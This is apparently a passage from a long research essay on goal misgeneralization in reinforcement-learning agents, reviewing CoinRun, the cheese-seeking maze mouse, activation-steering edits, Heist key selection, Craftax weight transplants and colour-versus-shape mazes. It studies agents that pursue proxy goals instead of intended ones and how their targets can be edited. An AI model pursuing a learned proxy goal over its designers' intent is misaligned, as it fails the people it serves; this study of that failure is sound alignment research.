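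In one level shown by Armstrong and colleagues, their standard agent reaches the right-hand wall, with the coin visible behind the agent, and keeps jumping against the wall forever. This suggests a policy of responding to barriers by jumping right, since an agent that had reached its goal would have no particular reason to jump.

Training may have produced this rule because it is simple. jbkjr and Langosco suggest that running right is simple in terms of actions, since the agent only has to move as far right as possible. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* similarly argues that "go to the end of the level" takes fewer of the network's parameters to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". More settings of the network would then produce the simpler rule, and training would be more likely to find one of them. That comparison is a little unfair, because reaching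 the coin ends the level, so the real competitor is just "go to the coin". The post proposes experiments to test the idea but doesn't run them. If the explanation is right, though, it supports the heuristic reading, because the simplest way to implement "move right" is to make the right-moving actions likely in almost every picture, which doesn't require the network to represent a destination.

### The actor, the critic and the end wall

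Langosco and colleagues also examined the network's two outputs separately. They collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and compared the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They then calculated which pixels most affected the estimates and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. They caution that the coin may still have had some influence.

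It is tempting to say that the critic "wants" the wall, but a critic only makes forecasts. Training discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so in the game's own points a correct forecast is

10 × (chance of surviving to the coin) × 0.999^(steps to the coin).

This gives about 6.5 for a character 200 steps from the coin with an 80% chance of surviving, and about 9.8 for one 20 steps away and past the last obstacle. A good critic should therefore produce a high value near the end wall on the training levels. The wall and the coin always appeared together on those levels, so the critic could forecast well from the wall alone, but its forecast is wrong when the coin moves.

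The researchers then changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An actor heading for the place the critic rates highest should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value the wall, and neither had learned to seek the coin.

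As jbkjr and Langosco point out, the agent does not use the critic's estimate to choose its actions. The algorithm uses the critic during training, making an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic's estimate. Deleting the critic after training would not change how the agent plays. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that the agent at the permeable wall is ignoring its own estimate of where the reward is, because the actor never receives that estimate.

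The result is weak evidence against one simple picture of internal separation. The actor and the critic share most of the network. If those shared layers stored a single target that both outputs used, such as "the end wall", we would expect the actor to stop there. The evidence is weak because reaching the coin always ended the level in training, so the actor had no reason to learn to stop.

In the experiment, the agent went straight through the end wall, so "move right" describes the actor better than "reach the end wall" does. An agent can achieve the state of reaching the wall, but no place in the level would satisfy "move right", which describes a habit of movement as well as it describes a goal. The experiment that identifies the proxy goal most precisely therefore also makes that goal hard to distinguish from a heuristic.

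Summaries tend to omit this detail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that when the coin had moved, the agent ignored it and "navigated to its original location instead". This simplifies the finding, because the coin's original location was beside the end wall, where the critic's estimates peak, but the actor doesn't stop there when it can go further. The summary also suggests that the agent remembers a place and navigates to it, which nobody has shown for CoinRun.

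jbkjr and Langosco also looked for the coin inside a network. OpenAI researchers had previously analysed a CoinRun agent of their own in *Understanding RL Vision* and found a feature, meaning a pattern of activations, that seemed to detect coins, and the critic seemed to attach positive value to the coin. jbkjr and Langosco first confirmed that this agent also ran past moved coins. When they repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer received positive value. Several features now responded to coins, but along with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none of them appeared to detect the coin independently of its surroundings.

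If that is correct, even the network's recognition of the coin depended on the context in which the coin had appeared. But jbkjr and Langosco call the results somewhat inconclusive, and Jacob Hilton, one of the OpenAI researchers, gave two reasons for caution. The network had trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, so the test images were more unfamiliar than they had realized. They had also used the levels with moved coins to choose which features to examine and to measure their effect, so a coin feature could still have been present without being chosen. Hilton nevertheless had "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level.

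### How little variety changes the target

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. A commenter called adamShimi noticed that, in the 2021 version of the results, 2% had cut the failure rate by about a factor of three.

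Two per cent of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and if they take about as long as the others, the agent spends about 4 million time steps in them. But an agent that ran right and ignored the coin would lose surprisingly little reward, because it would still get the coin by accident in more than half of these levels. If it missed the coin in 41% of them, as the agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues did, it would lose the reward in only 0.8% of its training levels. That difference was enough to change how the agents behaved in most of their test runs.

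Shah and colleagues varied the range of positions instead, training an agent with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level. This was a bigger change than it sounds, because they chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length. The coin was therefore at 80%, 90% or 100%, and about two-thirds of the training levels had it short of the end. It is more impressive that the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, including much further left than any it had trained on, which a rule like "look for a coin near the end" would not have achieved. But a rule like "go right until a coin appears, then go to it" would have been enough, because every coin was still to the right of the starting point.

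### Rare levels and minimax regret

A little variety is not always enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their first theorem that standard training can end with the wrong goal if the share of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's reward, is no larger than training's margin of error, ε. Their second theorem concerns a different objective, *minimax expected regret*. An agent's regret in a level is the reward the best possible policy would get there minus the agent's own reward. An adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the objective is to find the policy with the smallest regret under that choice, rather than to average over a fixed set of levels.

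Suppose 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the best possible policy scores 1 in every level, and training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best. One policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly, while another pursues the intended goal in every level but is slightly clumsy. After deployment, 90% of the levels are distinguishing.

| | Proxy policy | Clumsy intended policy |
|---|---|---|
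| Score in ordinary levels | 1 | 0.985 |
| Score in distinguishing levels | 0 | 0.985 |
| Average score in training | 0.99 | 0.985 |
| Regret on the adversary's levels | 1 | 0.015 |
| Average score after deployment | 0.10 | 0.985 |

Both policies are acceptable under standard training, and the proxy policy even scores higher. Under minimax regret, the adversary gives the proxy policy only distinguishing levels, which raises that policy's regret to 1 and rules it out.

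The general proof starts with the case where the policy can see which level it is in. The best policy then has no regret on any level, so any policy that training accepts has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's levels. Since the adversary has chosen the worst levels for that policy, the policy's regret can't be larger on any other mixture of the same levels, including the one it meets after deployment. When the policy sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee is weaker by that amount.

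Real training methods only approximate this objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested several in three small grid worlds, where a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in a corner, find cheese that was usually on a dish, or collect keys to open chests. The standard method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed distribution. It produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing, though 1% was enough to prevent it in the dish task. The regret-based methods stored levels in which the agent seemed to have high regret and trained on those more often. In the corner task, they all avoided goal misgeneralization with 1% distinguishing levels. The most advanced one also made small random changes to the stored levels. Given exact regret values, it performed well in all three tasks, even with only 1 distinguishing level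 in 100,000.

That agent's training used exact regret, which requires knowing the best possible score in each level, and this is usually unknown. Without it, the methods estimated regret by comparing the agent's current score with the best it had achieved in that level. In the key task, agents rarely got a high score by chance in the distinguishing levels, so this estimate was too low, and the advanced method did worse than domain randomization. All the methods also require a correct reward in the distinguishing levels and the ability to train there.

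### Whether easy correction favours separability

Placing the coin at random in a few training levels can redirect a CoinRun agent from the end of the level to the coin, while it still clears obstacles. This might seem to support separability, the idea that the goal is a small component that training can set independently of the skill.

But both teams trained new agents on the varied levels rather than redirecting existing ones. Their results show that small differences in training can affect which of two rules a network learns, and that an agent following either rule can clear obstacles.

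A bundle of heuristics might also be easy to correct. A policy that runs right and jumps over obstacles needs only one extra response, "if a coin is near, go towards it", to get most of the moved coins. It can learn that response from a few thousand levels without having a separate goal. Easy correction therefore fits both readings, and I give it little weight as evidence for internal separation or general skill.

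The agent's skill may even depend on its target. In the 2021 results, adamShimi noticed that capability failures became more common as more of the training coins were placed randomly. adamShimi guessed that these agents had learned they had to do something more complicated than run right, but weren't yet competent at it. Fetching a coin from an awkward ledge may also be harder than running to the end. Either way, being good at reaching the end does not make an agent equally good at reaching coins, although a general skill at moving around the level should help with both.

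### An agent that learned to go back for the coin

One experiment did continue training an agent after its target had become ambiguous. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm for *concept extrapolation*, their term for extending what an agent learned in training to new situations. They write that the resulting agent solves the CoinRun problem with "no new reward information in the new environment". The procedure went as follows:

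1. The agent trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end, and recorded which situations led to reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly moving right, and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps. It received no reward there.
3. The algorithm compared the old and new data and produced two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
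4. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

On 50,000 test levels, this agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. A "prudent" version, which trained on the average of the two candidates instead of having a human choose between them, got it 65.42% of the time.

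The claim about reward information holds only for the prudent version, because the human choice, though only one bit, supplies the bit that the original training left open. Both versions also trained on the kind of level used to test them, whereas the original agent had never seen a moved coin. "Solves" is too strong a word as well. Armstrong and colleagues describe the improvement as more than fourfold, but this compares how far each agent exceeds the random right-moving policy. Missed coins fell from about 41% of levels to 28%, a reduction of a little under a third, and the researchers don't report how many of the remaining misses were deaths. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check, and two of the five researchers, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, worked for Aligned AI, the company that makes it.

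The extra training matters more to the question of separability than the algorithm does. It lasted only 100,000 time steps, one two-thousandth of the original 200 million. Afterwards, in the level where the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever, the retrained agent turned round and got the coin behind it. In another level, the standard agent stayed on the left, away from some monsters, while the retrained agent jumped straight to a coin near them and finished the level before they reached it. This is the best evidence of reusable skill that CoinRun has produced, because it shows that the agent's ability to move around a level was not permanently tied to running right and that brief training could direct it at something else.

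This evidence is still limited, because these are two illustrative levels and Armstrong and colleagues did not train a fresh network for the same 100,000 steps. A fresh network would probably have done worse, but it could have reached the coin in about 55% of levels just by learning to press right, so the old skill could have added at most roughly 16 percentage points. The new target, the coin, had also been the source of reward all along. Nobody has checked whether the same agent could learn as quickly to avoid coins or to stop halfway through a level.

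## The maze agent that chooses between the cheese and the corner

The CoinRun experiments did not show whether anything in the agent's network corresponds to its target. Researchers know more about a second agent from the same paper, a mouse that learned to find cheese in mazes. They can partly predict which way it will turn, and they have found numbers in its network that change with the cheese's position. They can often send the mouse somewhere else by changing those numbers.

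### Two ways of placing the cheese

In the original maze game, the cheese is in a random spot. At Hubinger's suggestion, Langosco and colleagues changed the game so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When they tested the agent with cheese in random places, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Turner, an alignment researcher who later examined the same group of networks, found that this agent never goes out of its way for cheese. The case closely resembles CoinRun, since the cheese and the corner coincided in every training maze.

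Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a square region in the top-right corner, varying the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with wider regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. But the researchers were surprised that the agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

This is surprising because going to the corner no longer earns full reward. If the cheese can be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, a mouse that walks to the corner and stays there misses any cheese that wasn't on its way. The discussion under *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a 2023 forum post, makes this point against describing the agent's goal as "go to the top-right region". The agents reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, so they must have learned some way of going to it.

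The corner is therefore not a proxy goal here in the usual sense. When an agent from the 5-by-5 regime walks past cheese in a test maze, it fails to use a tendency that it does have. It also gets the cheese in most test mazes, so the simple summary that "the maze agent ignores the cheese" is true only of the agent whose cheese never moved. (The mazes with coloured lines and the small mazes from the minimax-regret experiments involve other agents again.)

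### What decides the choice at a fork

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the network from the 5-by-5 regime. The network has 3.5 million parameters. It takes a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for the four moves and for staying put. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares.

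In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out the same, then split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes, then discarded the runs in mazes that had no decision square or had cheese inside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

They then used logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to predict whether the agent would get the cheese. Using three distances, the model was right in 82.4% of mazes not used for fitting, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese", which is a little over a third fewer errors. An increase in any of the three distances lowered the predicted probability that the agent would get the cheese. The table gives the model's accuracy when one of the distances is left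 out.

| Distance left out | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 75.9% |
| Steps along the path from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The group's earlier forum post reported 83.3% against a baseline of 69.1%, but it used a different sample of mazes and four features, so the two results are not directly comparable. The fourth feature was the distance from the decision square to the training region. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the region was farther away, which puzzled the researchers. A commenter found this natural, because a long walk to the corner should make the cheese more attractive. The group later dismissed the effect as a statistical artefact, because its direction depended on which other features were in the model.

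Mini and colleagues argue that if features of the maze predict the agent's choice between the cheese and the corner, its goal depends on context and is not picked at random. Predictability alone doesn't establish that the agent has several goals, since an agent with one fixed set of preferences would be predictable too. The particular features that predict the choice matter more.

Suppose the mouse valued the cheese at *V* and the corner at *W*, and discounted both by a factor γ for every step it had to walk. If the cheese is *c* steps from the decision square and the corner is *k* steps away, the mouse should choose the cheese when

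V · γ^c > W · γ^k, or equivalently c − k < log(V/W) / log(1/γ).

This rule uses only path lengths, so how close the cheese looks on the screen should not matter when there are walls in between. The distance from the cheese to the corner should not matter either, once *c* and *k* are fixed.

The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful of the three predictors of whether the mouse would go for the cheese. In one maze, the mouse left its route to the top-right corner for cheese four steps away. In another, it walked past cheese that was only two steps away and closer in a straight line, but farther from the corner. During training, all the cheese was near the corner, so the mouse's tendency to go for cheese seems to be strongest where the situation resembles training.

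The straight-line distance to the cheese also seemed to matter, even after controlling for path length. This would be expected if the mouse responds to a cue such as "cheese nearby in the picture" rather than planning its route. Turner had predicted this effect before the project began, based on *shard theory*, which holds that reinforcement learning produces many separate influences on an agent's decisions, each active in situations like those where it once led to reward.

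The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese is also the least certain of the three. Straight-line distance and path length are highly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate, and Mini and colleagues are more cautious about straight-line distance in their appendix than in the main text. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. The researchers also fitted the model to 13 networks with training regions from 3 to 15 squares wide. Straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected negative weight in nine, no weight in three and a positive weight in one, whereas the other two distances had negative weights in all 13. The evidence for path length is also more direct. When they redrew walls to lengthen the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the agent became much less likely to go to the cheese.

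Sometimes the agent goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. In one maze that the group used throughout its work, the agent settles on the right-hand side, well below the corner.

The single wrong goal "reach the corner" can't explain all of the agent's behaviour, because the agent usually gets the cheese and sometimes stops short of the corner. A fixed trade-off between the cheese and the corner explains more, but it misdescribes how distances affect the agent's choice. Several targets whose influence depends on the situation explain the behaviour best. This explanation is close to the view that the policy is a collection of context-dependent heuristics.

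A single, odd set of preferences might still explain the agent's behavior. The group suggested a mouse that values being near the top right at every step, also values the cheese, discounts the future and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubted that this explanation would survive detailed testing, but they hadn't tested it. The mixture of targets may also be partly due to narrow training. One reader predicted that an agent trained with cheese in two different corners would find it almost everywhere, and the better results from training with wider cheese regions support this. But even the agent trained with a region 15 squares wide occasionally ran past the cheese.

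### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The network is convolutional, so most of its layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Each filter outputs a grid of numbers, called a channel, and each number depends mainly on the corresponding part of the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels by eye and found eleven in which the high values sit where the cheese is and move when the cheese moves.

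They then tested whether the channels affect the mouse's choices:

1. They ran the network on one maze and noted its most likely action at the decision square.
2. They ran it on a second maze with different walls and recorded the activations of the eleven channels.
3. They ran it on the first maze again, replaced the eleven channels with the recorded ones, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

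Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese. They probably carry some other information too, since otherwise the second figure should have been close to zero.

The effect is weaker when averaged over every free square in 30 mazes. Swapping the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% with the cheese elsewhere and by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place, compared with 0.54% and 0.60% for eleven channels chosen at random. The averages are probably small because most squares lie in corridors, where the position of the cheese matters little. A bigger problem is that swapping the cheese channels had a larger effect than swapping random ones even when the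 cheese hadn't moved. The researchers suspect that they picked channels with a large influence on behaviour in general.

After the swaps, the agent responded to the recorded cheese location much as it does to real cheese, and ignored it under similar conditions. When that location was near the top-right corner, the mouse went to it. When it was at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, as it often does when real cheese is far from the corner.

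### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Mini and colleagues then tried to steer the mouse to a place they chose in the maze. They found the corresponding point in channel 55, which tracks the cheese, and set that one activation to +5.5, far above the value of about 0.6 that real cheese normally produces there. The mouse often walked to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese, although the researchers had changed only one of 32,768 activations and had not retrained the network.

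To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted each square in turn and computed a *normalized path probability*. For a target *t* steps from the start, this is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_t)^(1/t),

where each *p* is the probability of taking the correct next step along the shortest path. It is a kind of average probability per step. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, it came to 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone, and to 0.695 when they set one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels.

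These numbers are average probabilities per step, not rates of reaching the target. If every step had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk straight to a target ten steps away only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% at 0.695. The true chances vary widely between squares, and a mouse that hesitates or turns back may still arrive, but the averages show that control is far from complete. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers didn't find.

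The successful cases are still good evidence that the network partly separates its goal from its capabilities. If the mouse simply moved toward a bright spot in channel 55, it would run into walls and dead ends. To get round corners to a new target, the network has to combine the target's position with information about the passages, and the edit changed only the position. Changing a few numbers can therefore move the target without impairing the mouse's ability to follow passages. The paper contains no edit that impairs the mouse's navigation but not its choice of target.

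The failures are evidence against a general skill at reaching targets. The farther a target was from the path between the start and the top-right corner, the less likely the edited agent was to reach it. When a reader of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* asked how often the researchers could send the agent to the other corners of the largest mazes, one researcher guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

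The training setup probably explains this. Every successful run started at the bottom left and ended in the top-right region, so the agent only had to choose between side passages near the end. It could get full reward by following the main route and then making a short detour, so an agent that could find its way between any two squares would have done no better.

The failures are not conclusive, though. At every distance from the main route, the edit made the mouse more likely to reach the target. The path probability also mixes navigation with the choice of target. It is low both when the mouse can't find the way to the bottom right and when it could find the way but heads for the top right anyway. Distant real cheese often fails to attract this agent too, which suggests that at least some of the failures are due to weak attraction rather than poor navigation. Counting wrong turns only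 in runs where the mouse was clearly heading for the new target would help to distinguish these causes.

All the new targets were also places to walk to. Nobody got the mouse to keep away from a place or to visit two places in order, so the experiment is only a narrow test of general skill.

### Subtracting the cheese and adding the corner

The group also edited all 32,768 activations at once, with vectors they obtained by comparing two runs of the network. To compute the *cheese vector* for a maze, they put the mouse at the start and took

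(activations with the cheese present) − (activations with the cheese absent).

They then subtracted this vector at every step the mouse took through the maze. At the starting square, the subtraction restores the activations for a maze without cheese. Elsewhere it may not, because the vector was computed with the mouse at the starting square.

Across 100 mazes, the subtraction lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent, so the effect wasn't due to general disruption.

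Subtracting the vector seems mostly to stop the network from detecting cheese at a particular place, and the vector probably does not contain the mouse's desire for cheese. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, although in a few mazes the two differed. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, but a general desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. Adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, which is evidence against the vector containing a desire for cheese but is expected if the network already detects the cheese.

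Turner computed a second vector by opening a passage to the extreme top-right corner of a maze, running the network with the mouse at the start, and subtracting the activations for the original maze. Adding this *top-right vector* made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, including in the maze where it normally settles too low. A vector from one maze often worked in others, but one from a very small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. At twenty times the normal strength, the vector ruined the policy.

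Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner didn't know why. The researchers hypothesize that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the top right and that the vector raises it. But the vector might also carry the information that a passage leads to the extreme corner. The original mazes lack such a passage, so subtracting the vector would remove little, just as adding the cheese vector adds little. The published experiments fit either explanation.

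When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The influences of the cheese and the corner are therefore separate enough that the researchers could change one without cancelling the other, and the mouse could still walk through the maze when both had changed.

Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on every network that ever made detours for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the one with a 2-by-2 training region, which rarely makes them. The effect therefore holds across more than one training run, but all these networks share one architecture and one game.

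### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

A commenter on *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* asked why the researchers described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". The commenter suggested that the channel might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is, since moving the cheese should change what the agent believes about the maze rather than what it wants.

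One of the researchers replied that "motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the network attracts the mouse to a place that depends on where the cheese is. On this view, changing where the mouse takes the cheese to be is one way of changing its motivation. Any motivation must consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation individually. Another reply was that the channels are not interchangeable. Channels 42 and 88 both encode the position of the cheese, but each seems to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions.

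The commenter accepted that motivations consist of simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would give much control over a more capable agent. The commenter saw no obvious change to an agent's beliefs that would make it "put the red balls in the blue basket" unless it already tended to do so. The researcher agreed, and said the aim had been to understand learned motivations, not to find a practical way to control advanced systems.

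The objection seems right about separability. A false price in its list could make the flight-booking assistant book a different flight without changing the weights that form its goal. Even Barnett's imaginary lander, which has no stored goal, would land somewhere else if we painted the ground there red. False information can therefore redirect an agent whether its goal is a separate component, part of a bundle of heuristics or something in between.

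The replies do not remove this difficulty. A motivation has to consist of simpler parts, but those parts can still have different roles, as the list of flights and the weights do. If channels 42 and 88 feed different responses under different conditions, that supports the view that the agent has several context-bound ways of pursuing cheese, but it doesn't identify a part that determines *what* the agent pursues.

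The edits do show that this network keeps the target's position partly separate from its processing of the walls, and that the mouse's movements depend on that position. A policy that stored one fixed response for each complete picture of a maze would not work this way.

Testing for a separate goal requires an edit that changes what the target is, not only where it appears to be. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on robot control, makes this distinction in its experimental design. It describes a scene with a banana on the left and an apple on the right, and a robot instructed to pick up the banana. The aim is to make the robot pick up the apple instead by changing which object the model takes as its target, where the model sees the target, or how the model internally represents the target's location.

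The researchers test each kind of edit differently. They test the first in a scene where the two fruits have swapped places. An edit that changes the target from banana to apple should still lead the robot to the apple, while one that only makes it reach to the right should lead it to the banana. The cheese mazes don't allow this test because they contain only one object that the mouse has ever had reason to pursue.

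### The same agent in empty mazes

A later study put the same mouse in mazes of 15 by 15 squares with no inner walls. If the network stored the top-right corner as a destination, the mouse should have headed there from any square. It did so only near the edges and the other corners. In the middle of the maze, its movements had no clear direction.

The cheese affected the mouse's behaviour mainly when the mouse was near it. The researcher moved the mouse diagonally away from the cheese and measured how much removing the cheese changed the network's activations. In the later layers, the change was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and much smaller when it was about four squares away.

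The network detects the cheese wherever the mouse is, but the cheese makes much difference to the mouse's movements only when the two are close. Probes trained on the activations of single layers predicted whether the maze contained cheese, with perfect accuracy in most layers and about 90% accuracy in the final layer, which produces the actions. In the layer that contains the eleven cheese-tracking channels, a single activation was enough for high accuracy. Another probe on that layer predicted the distance between the mouse and the cheese, explaining 98% of the variation.

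This pattern suggests that the mouse responds to cheese only in certain contexts, and it shows why decoding a target from a network is weak evidence about whether the agent is pursuing it. The mouse's lack of direction in the middle is also evidence against a stored destination at the top right. However, the training mazes consist almost entirely of narrow passages, so the mouse may be lost in an empty maze because its navigation fails in open space. In that case, the result is weaker evidence about its target.

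### Agents with several targets

Another follow-up used Heist, a game from the same collection. In Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The researcher trained a smaller network than the mouse's, with 5 convolutional layers instead of 15, for about 800 million steps, and it learned the game almost perfectly. The researcher then placed the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each arm. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

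No channel in this network was reserved for one object. The same channels responded to all four, at different levels. This suggested a very crude edit, which was to add the same number to every activation in a layer. The effect depended on the layer and on the number:

| Layer | Number added | Object the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
| Last convolutional layer | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
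| Last convolutional layer | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Second convolutional layer | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |

The gem was harder to select. The best result was 50%, from an edit to the first layer. The agent could generally still move through the maze, although it more often failed to collect anything when the numbers were extreme.

These edits come closer to changing the target itself, because all four objects were visible and the agent switched from one to another. But the objection about beliefs applies here too. In normal play, activations rise as the agent collects objects, so adding a positive number imitates a later stage of the game. The agent may go for the green key because its network is in a state that normally means the blue key is gone. It would then still be following its usual order, but with a false belief about its progress. This doesn't explain why negative numbers lead to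 the red key, and the researcher had no firm explanation either.

A further test in the same maze supports the view that the layer's activations control where the agent goes, regardless of what is there. The researcher set the activations for three of the four arms to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time. When the objects changed places, it still avoided the arms with zeroed activations. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect.

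Probes gave some support for two stages of processing, in which the network first selects an object and then computes how to reach it. They identified the agent's current target with up to 99.3% accuracy in the convolutional layers. They identified the direction of its next move best in a later layer, with 67.3% accuracy. However, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use, and most of the results come from a single saved version of one network.

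*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* describes a less successful search for a goal inside an agent, in a much richer game called Craftax. The game resembles a two-dimensional Minecraft, in which the agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. This variety should favour a general ability that the agent can use for many different goals. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights, and it was trained for a billion steps.

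The researcher trained probes on the agent's activations to predict what it would achieve, gather, make or interact with next. These probes were accurate, but probes given only the agent's raw observations were just as accurate, because the situation usually made the next step obvious. Using the probes to edit the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals. The method that worked on the mouse failed here, at least with these candidate goals and this type of probe.

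Changing weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each with a reward for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches, gathering coal or placing stone on water. The researcher then found the weights that had changed most and transplanted only those into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights were enough for it to do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. With two sets of transplanted weights, it mostly pursued both tasks.

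The small number of changed weights is not good evidence that those weights contain the agent's goal and the others its skill. During retraining, the researcher heavily penalized changes to the weights, which encourages the network to adapt by changing only a few, so the small number is partly a product of the method. The changed weights also differed from task to task, with more overlap between similar tasks such as hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, so there was no common set of "goal weights" that could be adjusted to give the agent any goal.

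The post therefore interprets the result as evidence of reflexes tied to particular goals, which retraining can strengthen or weaken, and not of long-range reasoning that could serve any goal. The choice of tasks also weakens the result as evidence of general skill, because most of them had already earned the agent some reward in its original training, and even placing stone on water had helped it get around. An agent could be switched among things it already does without having skills it could use for anything else.

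## Mazes with a yellow line: agents that follow a colour channel

In CoinRun and the cheese mazes, a place or direction misled the agent. Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which location could not serve as a cue. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent took the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

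"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" interprets the agent's choice of a yellow gem over a red line as generalizing by colour rather than shape. The paper counts this as goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. The training reward doesn't settle what they meant, since the gem matches the original yellow line in colour and the red line matches it in shape.

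Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this completely erased the line in about half and the gem in about 20%. They therefore call the 89% result relatively weak.

The flaw probably doesn't explain the whole result. Suppose an agent had no preference, went to the only visible object when there was just one, and otherwise chose at random. It would take the gem in 50% + (80% − 50%)/2 = 65% of runs.

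### A smaller maze and two separate scores

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the maze to remove these problems. The new maze was always 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends, so an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible after shrinking. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, down from 40 hours, and they trained over 1,000 agents. The first agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in 2022.

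In most of their experiments, they trained 100 agents in exactly the same way except for the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels and gave it two scores:

- *capability* is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach either object, which is about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that acts at random;
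- *preference* is the share of runs in which it reaches a particular object first.

An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. In a test of how often this happens, an agent placed in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time. Choosing one object 80% of the time is therefore counted as a full preference.

Both scores come from the same runs, unlike in CoinRun, and the capability score doesn't depend on which object the agent takes. But an agent that can find its way will still score badly if it recognizes neither object, because it has nothing to head for. The average number of steps can also be misleading. An agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of levels and gets stuck for the full 500 in the rest averages about 200, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek say such cases are rare.

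### Red, green and blue lines

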